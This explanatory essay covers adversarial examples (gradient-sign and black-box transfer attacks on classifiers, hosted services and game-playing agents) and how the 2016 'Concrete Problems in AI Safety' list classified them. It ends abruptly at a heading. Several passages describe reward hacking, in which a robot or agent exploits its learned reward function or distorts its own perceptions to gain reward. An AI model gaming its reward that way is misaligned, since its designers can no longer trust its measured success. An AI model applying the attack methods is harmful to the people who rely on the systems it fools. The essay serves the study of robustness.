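# Adversarial examples and the 2016 list of AI accident problems

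## What are adversarial examples, and what was known about them by June 2016?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. In the usual illustration, an attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels by amounts that a person can hardly see. The classifier then gives the altered copy an absurd label with high confidence. Researchers at Google, Facebook and two universities coined the name in December 2013. By then, security researchers had studied the same weakness in spam and malware filters for about a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, listed five accident problems for AI systems, and adversarial examples were not one of them. A few of the results that people now associate with the subject came later, which matters when judging that choice.

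### A wide definition and a narrow one

The term "adversarial example" is used in two ways. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) applies it to any input "specially crafted to cause a machine learning model to produce an incorrect output". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses it more narrowly, for an example from the dataset with a small change chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible, so that the model gives a confident wrong answer. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so the difference reflects loose usage more than disagreement. A spam email stuffed with innocent words meets the wide definition but may not meet the narrow one. The plain term is best kept for the wide sense, with "small perturbation" added for the narrow one.

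Calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure its size. To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers, x, and a perturbation is another list of the same length, η. The l_p norms are standard measures of the size of η. The l_∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single number in the list. The l_2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and l_0, which is only loosely a norm, counts how many numbers changed. An attack paper picks one of these norms and a limit, usually written as ε. With an l_∞ limit, the attacker may change every pixel at once, provided that no pixel changes by more than ε. As late as August 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) surveyed the existing attacks under just three headings: l_2, l_∞ and l_0.

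Goodfellow and his co-authors used the max norm because a classifier should not react to a change too small for the camera to record. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range.

### Spam and malware filters

Security researchers approached the problem by studying attackers rather than images. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), researchers began to question the security of machine learning in 2004, and two early works showed that a limited number of well-chosen changes to an email would get it past a linear spam filter. Such a filter gives each feature of the email a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold. Real spammers used the same approach, misspelling telltale words or padding their messages with words from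 legitimate mail.

In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented the conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the online copy dates from 2017), which extended this to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. They began with a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, what she knows about the system and what she can change. The two extremes of attacker knowledge are now called white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its trained parameters, while a black-box attacker only observes its outputs. Biggio and colleagues studied one attacker with perfect knowledge and another who knew the type of classifier and the features it used but had to train her own substitute classifier.

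The detector computes a score g(x) and flags the file when the score is positive. The attacker lowers g(x) by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping in the direction in which the score falls fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original file.

Their main experiment concerned PDF files that carry malware. The detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions and measured distance as the number of keywords added. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files and set the threshold so that 0.5% of benign files would raise a false alarm. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that sums weighted features much as the spam filters did. The attack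 simply raised the count of the most heavily weighted keyword until it reached a cap, then moved on to the next. The attacker with a stand-in classifier, trained on only 100 files that the target had labelled, did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so gradient descent stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards regions with many legitimate files, and the attack could make progress again. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks, contrary to an earlier report.

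In the PDF experiment, the altered file had to keep working as malware, and the attacker could add only a limited number of keywords. The file did not have to look like the original.

### The discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied how deep networks represent images. They started from the common assumption that a tiny change to an image should not change its label. To test this, they took an image x and searched for the smallest perturbation r, measured in the l_2 norm, that would make the network give x + r a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label.

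The method produced adversarial examples for every network and image tested. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. In the published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

Adversarial perturbations can reduce accuracy more than much larger random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

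They also found that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. In the strictest test, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half, at a distortion of 0.062, caused an error rate of 26.2% in a differently shaped network trained on the same half. In a network trained on the other half, they caused an error rate of only 5.9%, a weak effect given that random noise of about the same size caused 2.4%. When the perturbations were scaled up to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for noise. Transfer therefore depended heavily on the size of the perturbation.

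They offered only a guess at the explanation. Adversarial examples might be extremely rare points that still lie close to every ordinary image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they did not know how often such points occur.

### The linear account and the fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow and co-authors argued that adversarial examples result from the linearity of deep networks combined with the large number of pixels in an image, not from extreme non-linearity, as others had speculated. Their argument leads to a method of attack with little extra work.

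Let L(x) be the loss, the quantity that training pushes down; it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Its gradient ∇L is a list with one entry g_i per pixel, and each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel goes up. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g_1η_1 + g_2η_2 + … + g_nη_n

The attacker wants that sum as large as possible, and may move each pixel by at most ε. The terms do not interact, so she can treat them one at a time. If g_i is positive she raises the pixel by the full ε, and if it is negative she lowers it by the full ε; either way the term comes to ε|g_i|, and no permitted change does better. Writing all of this at once gives the fast gradient sign method:

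x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training performs at every step. The L-BFGS search required a whole optimisation for each image.

In a linear model, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each value has a weight of magnitude 0.01 and changes by ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues used this ε on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, where it corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Each change then moves the score by 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by the square root of 150,528 (about 388) times 0.00007, or about 0.03.

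Both changes have the same l_∞ size. If the score is the log-odds of some class, a model that starts at −5 gives that class a probability of 0.7%. The aligned change raises it to about 99.6%, while the random one makes no practical difference. The gap also widens with resolution, since the aligned effect grows with the number of pixels n and the random effect only with √n. Equal weights simplify the arithmetic, but the argument also holds for unequal weights, because the aligned effect depends on their average magnitude.

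The method is exact for a model that really is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. People can still read the digits after a change this large on the 0-to-1 scale, because MNIST digits are nearly all ink or no ink. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that common deep networks are also close enough to linear for the method to work, since designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train. With the same ε, a maxout network, one such design, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a related network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

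The account also explained transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that hurts one model should hurt another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a simple linear classifier examples made for the maxout network. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When they tested a much less linear network, whose units respond only near particular points, its errors matched the maxout network's 54.3% of the time when both erred. The researchers acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

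The success of such a crude attack is decent evidence that the linear explanation is partly right, but the strict version has not held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random one. Readers in mid-2016 had a simple theory and an effective attack that took little compute, but they did not have this result.

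### Training on adversarial examples

The speed of the fast gradient method also made adversarial training practical as a defence. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples against the model as it learns and training it on them with the correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with some success, but their search for examples was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its fast-gradient copy, and they generated new copies throughout training to match the changing model. They noted that this can be seen as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary, which later work formulated as a min-max problem.

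Adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% for an earlier network without adversarial training to an average of 0.782% for the larger final network trained with it. So in 2014, adversarial training seemed to be a way to improve models generally as well as to defend them against adversarial examples.

Adversarial training gave only partial protection. The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, which is about the easiest test possible, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on random noise was not an effective substitute. A network trained on images with ±ε added to each pixel at random still got 86.2% of the adversarial digits wrong, as the arithmetic above suggests. Averaging the outputs of several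 networks did not help much either, since an ensemble of twelve had an error rate of 91.1% on examples made against the whole ensemble.

### Images of nothing

Also in December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that fooled networks without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly made random changes and kept whichever image the network assigned to some class with the highest confidence. On MNIST, the resulting images looked like static or abstract strokes, but within 200 generations the network's median confidence that they were particular digits had reached 99.99%.

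Results on ImageNet were more mixed. Images evolved pixel by pixel reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 of the 1,000 classes got an image above 99%. Images evolved through a small pattern-generating network that favours symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11% in a quarter of the time. Many of these images had some features of the class. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on white, but no person would have named it without a hint.

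Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. After fifteen rounds on MNIST, evolution still found new images that the networks classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

These are adversarial examples only in the wide sense, because they have no correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues called them "rubbish class" examples and showed that evolution is hardly needed to make them. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, and 98.35% of the time it gave some digit a probability above one half. A model can evidently be confident about inputs unlike its training data, even when nobody has searched for inputs that fool it.

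### Attacks without access to the model

Most of these experiments assumed that the attacker could compute the model's gradients, which a real attacker often cannot. In February 2016, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to use transfer to attack a model without computing its gradients. Their target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine learning service. They had uploaded the training images, but MetaMind chose the classifier's design, kept it hidden, and returned only a label for each image they sent.

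The researchers had the MetaMind service label 150 digits and trained a local substitute network on those labels. They then shifted each image in the direction that most changed the substitute's output, had the service label the new images, and retrained the substitute. They did this for six rounds. The substitute's accuracy on MNIST was only 81.20%, against 94.97% for the target, but it was meant to copy the target's decision boundaries, not to read digits well. Fast-gradient examples made on the substitute at ε = 0.3 fooled the MetaMind classifier 84.24% of the time. When the starting set was 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the examples fooled it 78.72% of the time.

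In a second test on traffic signs, Papernot and his co-authors attacked a target they had trained on their own machine, and between 64% and 69% of the altered images fooled it. They raised the prospect of a car mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign, though they altered digital images, not physical signs. An alteration with an ε of 0.3 is visible, but they claimed that people would still recognise what the image shows.

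The *Transferability* paper followed in May 2016, a month before the accident list. Papernot and colleagues measured transfer between quite different kinds of model, all trained on digits. A decision tree, which has no gradients, misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for a logistic regression model. Deep networks were the most resistant to examples made for other kinds of model, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. The main result was an attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which showed that keeping a model secret was not much of a defence. After only 800 queries, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial inputs and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

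### Photographed printouts

In all of this work, the attacker gave the model an exact array of numbers. A robot or a car gets its input through a camera, which might not preserve a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested this, and its result is the one people most often cite for the claim that adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory. The paper appeared in July 2016, after the accident list.

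Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs with full knowledge of the classifier, Inception v3. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and cropped the pictures out. They deliberately did nothing to help the perturbations survive this process. For each attack and each ε, they used 102 randomly chosen images.

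With the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed clean images and 36.4% of the photographed adversarial ones, almost the same as its 36.3% on the adversarial files before printing. Stronger digital attacks were less effective once printed. An iterative method that steered each image towards the label the network thought least likely cut accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy rose to 60.0% after printing and photographing, not far below the 71.1% for clean prints. Printing and photographing seem to destroy finer perturbations more easily. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app running a different model from the one they had attacked, but they demonstrated this with several printed images and reported no success rate.

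They called their figures a lower bound because they expected an attacker who modelled the camera to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports that expectation and also makes the original result look more fragile. It repeated the printout experiment with ε between 2 and 16. Printing destroyed the perturbations of the ordinary digital attacks, so the classifier recognised the pictures correctly, while attacks that accounted for printing and photographing often reduced its accuracy to zero.

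## How did the 2016 accident list deal with adversarial examples?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) dealt with adversarial examples in two places. They discussed them briefly as one way for an AI system to exploit its own reward function, and they cited attacks on machine learning systems under security, which they kept separate from accidents. They did not explain why they left adversarial examples out of the five problems. The most likely reason is that they defined accidents by the designer's mistakes rather than an attacker's actions, but this is an inference, and their definition excludes adversarial examples less clearly than it first seems to.

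### What counted as an accident

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. Its introduction lists the design mistakes as choosing the wrong objective function, taking too little care over the learning process, and making other implementation errors. An objective function is the quantity a system is trained to maximise. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, the reward function serves as the objective.

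Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. They called this second problem reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's intent.

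The problem of scalable oversight arises in other cases, where the designer knows the right objective but checking it often is impractical. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.

The remaining accidents happen even though the objective is right, because the system acts on mistaken beliefs. Its training data may be too sparse or badly chosen, or the model may not be expressive enough. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, which is a problem of safe exploration. A robot trained on a factory floor might use dangerous methods in an office because of distributional shift, a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those it meets in use.

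Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the most advanced systems at the time. Adversarial examples easily met both conditions, so a lack of practical research to do cannot explain why they were left off the list.

### Six sentences on "adversarial counterexamples"

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security among several concerns about AI, including privacy and fairness. For security, it cites the black-box attack by Papernot and colleagues, which fooled MetaMind's digit classifier. The paper expresses strong support for work on security, but its own subject is "another class of problem".

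"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls adversarial examples "adversarial counterexamples". Its only real discussion of them is six sentences in Section 4, on reward hacking, split between two lists. The first list gives six ways reward hacking can arise, one of which is "abstract rewards". A sophisticated reward function has to refer to concepts that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a goal has been met, so designers may have to train a neural network to recognise them. Amodei and colleagues cite Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues to show that such networks can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples. They add that a learned reward function with many inputs may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one dimension.

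Let r(s) be the reward that a network assigns to a camera image s, and c(s) the true cleanliness of the office. Training brings r close to c on the training images. The robot then looks for actions that lead to the highest r. If r is far above c for some image and the robot can produce that image, it gains reward by doing so. In the linear example worked out earlier, tiny aligned changes raised a score by about 10.5. If r were that score, the changes would increase the robot's reward as much as cleaning that added 10.5.

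Here the system in training attacks its own reward function, with no malicious person involved. Amodei and colleagues write that the system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". They ran no experiment on this, and evidence that optimisation exploits learned rewards came later.

The second list, of ten possible remedies, includes "counterexample resistance". Designers could borrow existing defences, chiefly adversarial training. The choice of architecture might also help, as might weight uncertainty, in which a network keeps a range of plausible values for each weight. Amodei and colleagues had limited expectations for this approach because adversarial counterexamples are "just one manifestation of reward hacking".

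Taken literally, that phrase would make every adversarial example a case of reward hacking, which cannot be right for a classifier that pursues no reward in use, such as the digit reader at MetaMind. The phrase presumably refers to counterexamples to a learned reward function, although the entry opens with a worry about "learned components of our systems" in general, which would include a robot's vision.

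Another of the ten remedies is closer to the adversarial examples literature than Amodei and colleagues pointed out. They suggest making the reward function itself an agent, which would search on the designer's behalf for adversarial examples, in this case situations that the system rates as highly rewarding but a person would rate as poor. They also recommend experiments in environments with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and so appear to earn a high reward. In one variant, a simulated agent alters the light around it. Such an agent would in effect be making adversarial examples for its own sensors, but Amodei and colleagues do not connect the two ideas or propose any experiment on adversarial examples as such.

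### Security, abuse and the silent sections

Section 8 briefly surveys neighbouring fields, including security, which covers what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system, and abuse, which covers how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others. A footnote distinguishes attacks against a legitimate system, such as a criminal trying to fool a face recognition system, from attacks by a system that an adversary controls, such as a "smart hacker" program that a criminal trains to break into a website. The face recognition case is an adversarial example in the wide sense of the term.

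Amodei and colleagues cite four of the works on adversarial examples described in the previous section. They cite Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues only under reward hacking, and Papernot and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues only under security. Placing Nguyen and colleagues under security is odd, because their experiments involved no attacker, only an evolutionary search for images that a network would score highly. Of the four works, theirs best shows what an optimiser might do to a learned reward function, so it would have suited the discussion of reward hacking.

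"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not mention adversarial examples in its sections on side effects, scalable oversight, safe exploration or distributional shift. The omission is unsurprising for side effects but more of a gap for scalable oversight, where one proposal is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions when the true reward is unavailable. Such a model is the kind of target for adversarial examples that the paper worries about a few pages earlier. The scalable oversight section does warn that using approximations that are easier to evaluate makes reward hacking worse, and it describes a hypothetical agent that changes the displayed score of a video game without changing the real one, but it does not repeat the earlier point about adversarial counterexamples.

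In its section on safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews methods that optimise for the worst case. The worst cases there are rare catastrophes that nobody designed and that an agent might cause by accident, such as crashing a robot helicopter into the ground.

The absence of adversarial examples is most striking in the discussion of distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues warn that a safety check that depends on a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, may fail silently when real data differ enough from the training data. An altered road sign would be a natural example, but they write about speech recognisers that are confidently wrong when the speech is noisy, and propose experiments with noisy and accented recordings.

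### Three possible reasons

The authors did not explain the omission in their statements around the time of publication. The two launch announcements, Olah's (2016) *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and OpenAI's (2016) *Concrete AI safety problems*, describe the five problems without mentioning adversarial examples. So does a long interview with Dario Amodei that Conn (2016) published two months later as *Transcript*. Amodei traced his interest in safety to failures that nobody had provoked, in speech recognisers that failed on accents and background noise and in Google software that labelled photographs of people of colour as gorillas. Near the end he mentioned "Internet security issues", but only alongside unfairness and economic harm in a list of other social effects of AI that people agree on preventing. Amodei's (2017) slides for a January 2017 talk, *Opportunities for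 Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe*, list the same five problems and again omit adversarial examples.

The 2016 paper credits an earlier essay by one of its co-authors as an inspiration, and that essay has the same emphasis. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt (2015) called machine learning models "fragile" because their performance can collapse when the data change. His example was a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on a superficially similar one. He also discussed cyber-attacks, but he meant attacks that people carry out with the help of AI, which the 2016 paper would class as abuse.

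The authors knew the subject. They thank Ian Goodfellow for helpful discussions, and one of their six references on security is a paper by Steinhardt himself, on crowdsourcing with dishonest participants. They don't state their reason, but the text suggests three possible ones.

The best-supported explanation for the list's treatment of adversarial examples is that an attacker is not a design error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents by poor design and says at the start that security is a different class of problem. This would also explain why it discusses adversarial examples in two places. A criminal who fools a face recogniser is a security problem, while a robot that fools its own reward function is an accident because the fault is in its design.

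However, Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident also covers attacks that use adversarial examples. Section 2 restates the definition as any situation in which a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results, regardless of where the input came from. A car that drives through an altered stop sign fits that description. It also fits their third origin of accidents, since the car had the right objective but wrong beliefs. And on the linear account, the leading explanation of adversarial examples in mid-2016, an attacker exposes a weakness that the design already had. Amodei and colleagues partly concede the overlap when they write that many of the topics in Section 8 are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. They seem to have separated attacks from accidents to divide up the work, without denying that attacks can cause accidents.

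The topic already had a large literature. In *The security of machine learning*, another of the six security references, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) had already surveyed what they called a "rich set of work". They classified attacks along three axes: whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the finished model, whether she wants harmful inputs let through or legitimate ones blocked, and whether she has a particular input in mind or will take any that works. The resulting eight classes cover attacks such as a spammer rewording his messages to get past a fixed filter. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, later dated the rise of the field to about a decade before their survey.

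But other problems made the list despite having a large literature. Amodei and colleagues write that both safe exploration and distributional shift had a sizable body of prior work, and that safe exploration was arguably the most studied of their five problems. Olah told readers of the launch post that researchers had already thought "quite a bit" about most of the problems, and OpenAI noted that many of them were not new. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei said he wanted to bring together the existing research, which was scattered across unrelated parts of the literature and often tied to particular applications.

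A narrower version of this explanation might be correct. Machine learning security had its own community and taxonomy, so there was less need to collect its work in one place than there was for the scattered work on accidents. Amodei's remarks are compatible with this, but he did not say it.

The 2016 list's discussion of reward hacking covers adversarial attacks on learned reward functions, but little else. Suppose someone lays a rug in an office with a pattern that makes a cleaning robot's vision system miss a step, and the robot falls. This isn't reward hacking, because the robot was still trying to clean the floor and fell because it misread the scene. Nearly all the attacks published by June 2016 were of this kind, aimed at classifiers of images, emails or files. For dealing with them, the list offers only a pointer to adversarial training and some references on security.

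The authors' interest in reinforcement learning may also have contributed. They thought agents that act on the world could do far more harm than systems that only make recommendations, and research on adversarial examples had so far been about classifiers. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because much of their section on distributional shift is about ordinary prediction.

### An attacker who moves last

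Among the five problems, distributional shift most resembles adversarial examples. In both, a model that does well on its training distribution does badly on other inputs. Amodei and colleagues call the training distribution p_0 and the distribution in use p\*. They want a model to perform well on p\* often, and to detect when it is performing badly.

R(f, p) is the error rate of a model f on inputs drawn from a distribution p. In an ordinary shift, p\* may be unknown, but it does not depend on f. For example, the layout of an office does not change in response to a particular robot's weaknesses. If the designers collect data from the office and retrain the model, R(f, p\*) should fall, and it will stay down until the office changes for some other reason.

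Barreno and colleagues had described the adversarial case as a game. Adapted to the notation of the 2016 paper, it runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a training procedure H, and the attacker chooses a procedure A for picking the test distribution.
2. Nature draws the training data X from p_0, and training produces the model f = H(X).
3. The attacker's procedure produces p\* = A(X, f).
4. The model faces inputs from p\*, and its errors determine the cost.

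The difference lies in step 3, where f appears as an input to the choice of p\*. How much of f the attacker can see depends on the setting. At one extreme she knows everything, and at the other she can only send queries or guess. If she has full knowledge and can choose any distribution in some permitted set Q, she picks the one with the highest error rate. The defender's task therefore changes from

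minimise R(f, p\*) over f, for one fixed p\*

to

minimise over f the maximum of R(f, p) over all p in Q.

In the special case of small perturbations, Q contains every distribution that the attacker can reach by moving each input from p_0 by at most ε without changing its correct label. The maximum then equals the share of ordinary inputs that have at least one error within ε. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe both benign and adversarial changes in terms of the test distribution. A model may do worse because somebody has switched to a different camera, or because an adversary has chosen a test distribution that is exceptionally difficult for that model.

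Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 equally likely inputs wrong, an error rate of 1%. A shift that makes those 100 inputs twice as common raises the rate to 2%. An attacker who can choose her input finds one of the 100 and sends it every time, so the error rate is 100%. If the designers then fix half of the errors, the ordinary rate drops to 0.5% and the rate after the shift drops to 1%. The rate under attack stays at 100%, because the attacker can send one of the remaining 50, and it won't fall until the designers have removed every error she can find.

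Several of the methods that Amodei and colleagues review for distributional shift have difficulty with adversarial examples. One is importance weighting, which gives each training example x the weight p\*(x)/p_0(x), where p_0 is the training distribution and p\* is the test distribution. It assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same, and adversarial examples usually satisfy this, since an altered picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. But the weights require p\*, which depends on how attackers respond to the trained model and changes again when the designers retrain it. The weights can also be enormous. If an input has a probability of one in a billion under p_0 and the attacker sends it half the time, its weight is 500 million, and a training set of ordinary size will almost certainly not contain it. Amodei and colleagues warn that the method breaks down when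 p_0 and p\* are far apart.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests training on several distributions in the hope that the model will perform well on a new one. Adversarial training is similar, except that it has to generate new examples as the model changes. Adversarial examples also make it harder to meet the paper's second requirement, that a model detect when it is performing badly. Some of the cited methods estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data by assuming that certain errors are independent of one another. An attacker has no reason to satisfy this assumption, and the transfer experiments had already shown that one altered image can mislead several models.

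So the two problems are related, but solving the ordinary one would not solve the adversarial one. What the formal comparison does not support is the line between accidents and security. Whether p\* depends on the model is one question, and whether anybody means harm is another:

| | Nobody means harm | Somebody means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **p\* does not depend on the model** | A factory robot goes to work in an office | A spammer misspells words out of habit, without testing the filter |
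| **p\* depends on the model** | A robot seeks out states that its learned reward function overrates | An attacker computes a perturbation against a particular classifier |

Amodei and colleagues separated the problems by column. The lower left cell is reward hacking, and it also includes one of their examples, in which a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, making them more popular and changing the data it will see next. Barreno and colleagues, writing about security, cared more about the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They called learning when that assumption fails "the crux of the secure learning problem" and noted that it often fails without an attacker. Later lists also grouped problems across the columns. *Unsolved ML Safety Problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), for instance, put adversarial examples and rare natural events together under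 robustness.

Designers can measure how a model copes with an ordinary distributional shift by collecting one test set and reusing it for every later model. Testing against adversarial examples requires a new search for each model, because the inputs that fooled the last model may be harmless to the next, which will have its own errors.

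## How did later safety agendas classify adversarial examples?

Researchers were calling adversarial examples a safety problem within eight months of the 2016 list. Most later research agendas put them under robustness, alongside distributional shift, and two of the 2016 list's authors helped write one of those agendas. Standards bodies and lawmakers have more often treated them as a security problem. The label matters most in law, where it can affect what evidence a company must produce.

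### "A concrete problem in AI safety"

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (February 2017) called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety", which recalls the title of the 2016 paper. None of the post's six authors had written that paper, so the post doesn't show that the list's authors had changed their minds. It gives the view of specialists, including Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, whose attacks the 2016 paper had cited.

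The same sentence describes adversarial examples as "a good aspect of security to work on". The six researchers used both labels, safety and security, which Amodei and colleagues had kept separate. They argued that people who study AI safety usually think about its hardest question, how to make agents far more intelligent than humans behave as their designers intend. Adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms already behave in ways their designers do not intend. This is close to the 2016 definition of an accident, with an attacker exposing the failure.

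They also thought the problem suited research because people could work on it in the short term, yet it was hard enough to need serious effort. To show the difficulty, they described a defence that fails. Most attacks follow the model's gradient, so designers might make an image classifier report only its top label and hide the probabilities. A tiny change to a picture then usually leaves the output the same, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. But the classifier still misreads every picture it misread before. The attacker can still train a substitute for it, as Papernot and colleagues did for MetaMind's classifier, and examples made on the substitute often fool the defended model.

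This is called gradient masking, and OpenAI's researchers found that the two best defences of the time, adversarial training and defensive distillation, did it by accident. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model assigns. Examples transferred from another model often fooled the defended models even when a direct attack failed. This finding may support the safety label better than the argument the researchers gave, because a masked model looks safer in its designers' own tests while its errors remain.

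### Attacks on agents that play games

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended the attacks from classifiers to agents, the systems that had most worried Amodei and colleagues. A policy is the function that chooses an agent's action based on what it observes. All five authors also wrote the OpenAI post, which cites their results.

They trained policies on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting points and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. Each policy saw the last four frames of the game as 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images, a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

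The fast gradient sign method needs a correct answer to push the model away from, but a frame of Pong isn't labeled with one. Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy's preferred action was correct and changed the pixels to make that action less likely. DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. To compute the attack, the researchers converted those values into probabilities.

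With ε = 0.001, the attack in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. The threat is limited because a change this small disappears when the frame is stored as an 8-bit image, so the attacker needs access to the numbers being fed into the network.

A second version of the attack fixed the total change and let the attacker concentrate it on the pixels that mattered most. At ε = 0.001, the total is 28,224 × 0.001, or about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. For the same ε, this version did the most damage. In one example from Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

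Attacks were less effective when the attacker could not see the target policy. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm were weaker, and those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm were even weaker, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable.

The experiment by Huang and colleagues does not fit neatly into the 2016 categories. The agents had the right objective and their reward function was untouched, so this was not reward hacking, the only accident problem under which the 2016 paper had discussed adversarial examples. Losing a game of Pong harms nobody, though, and Huang and colleagues were speculating when they suggested that paint on a road might mislead a self-driving car.

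### DeepMind's friend and foe

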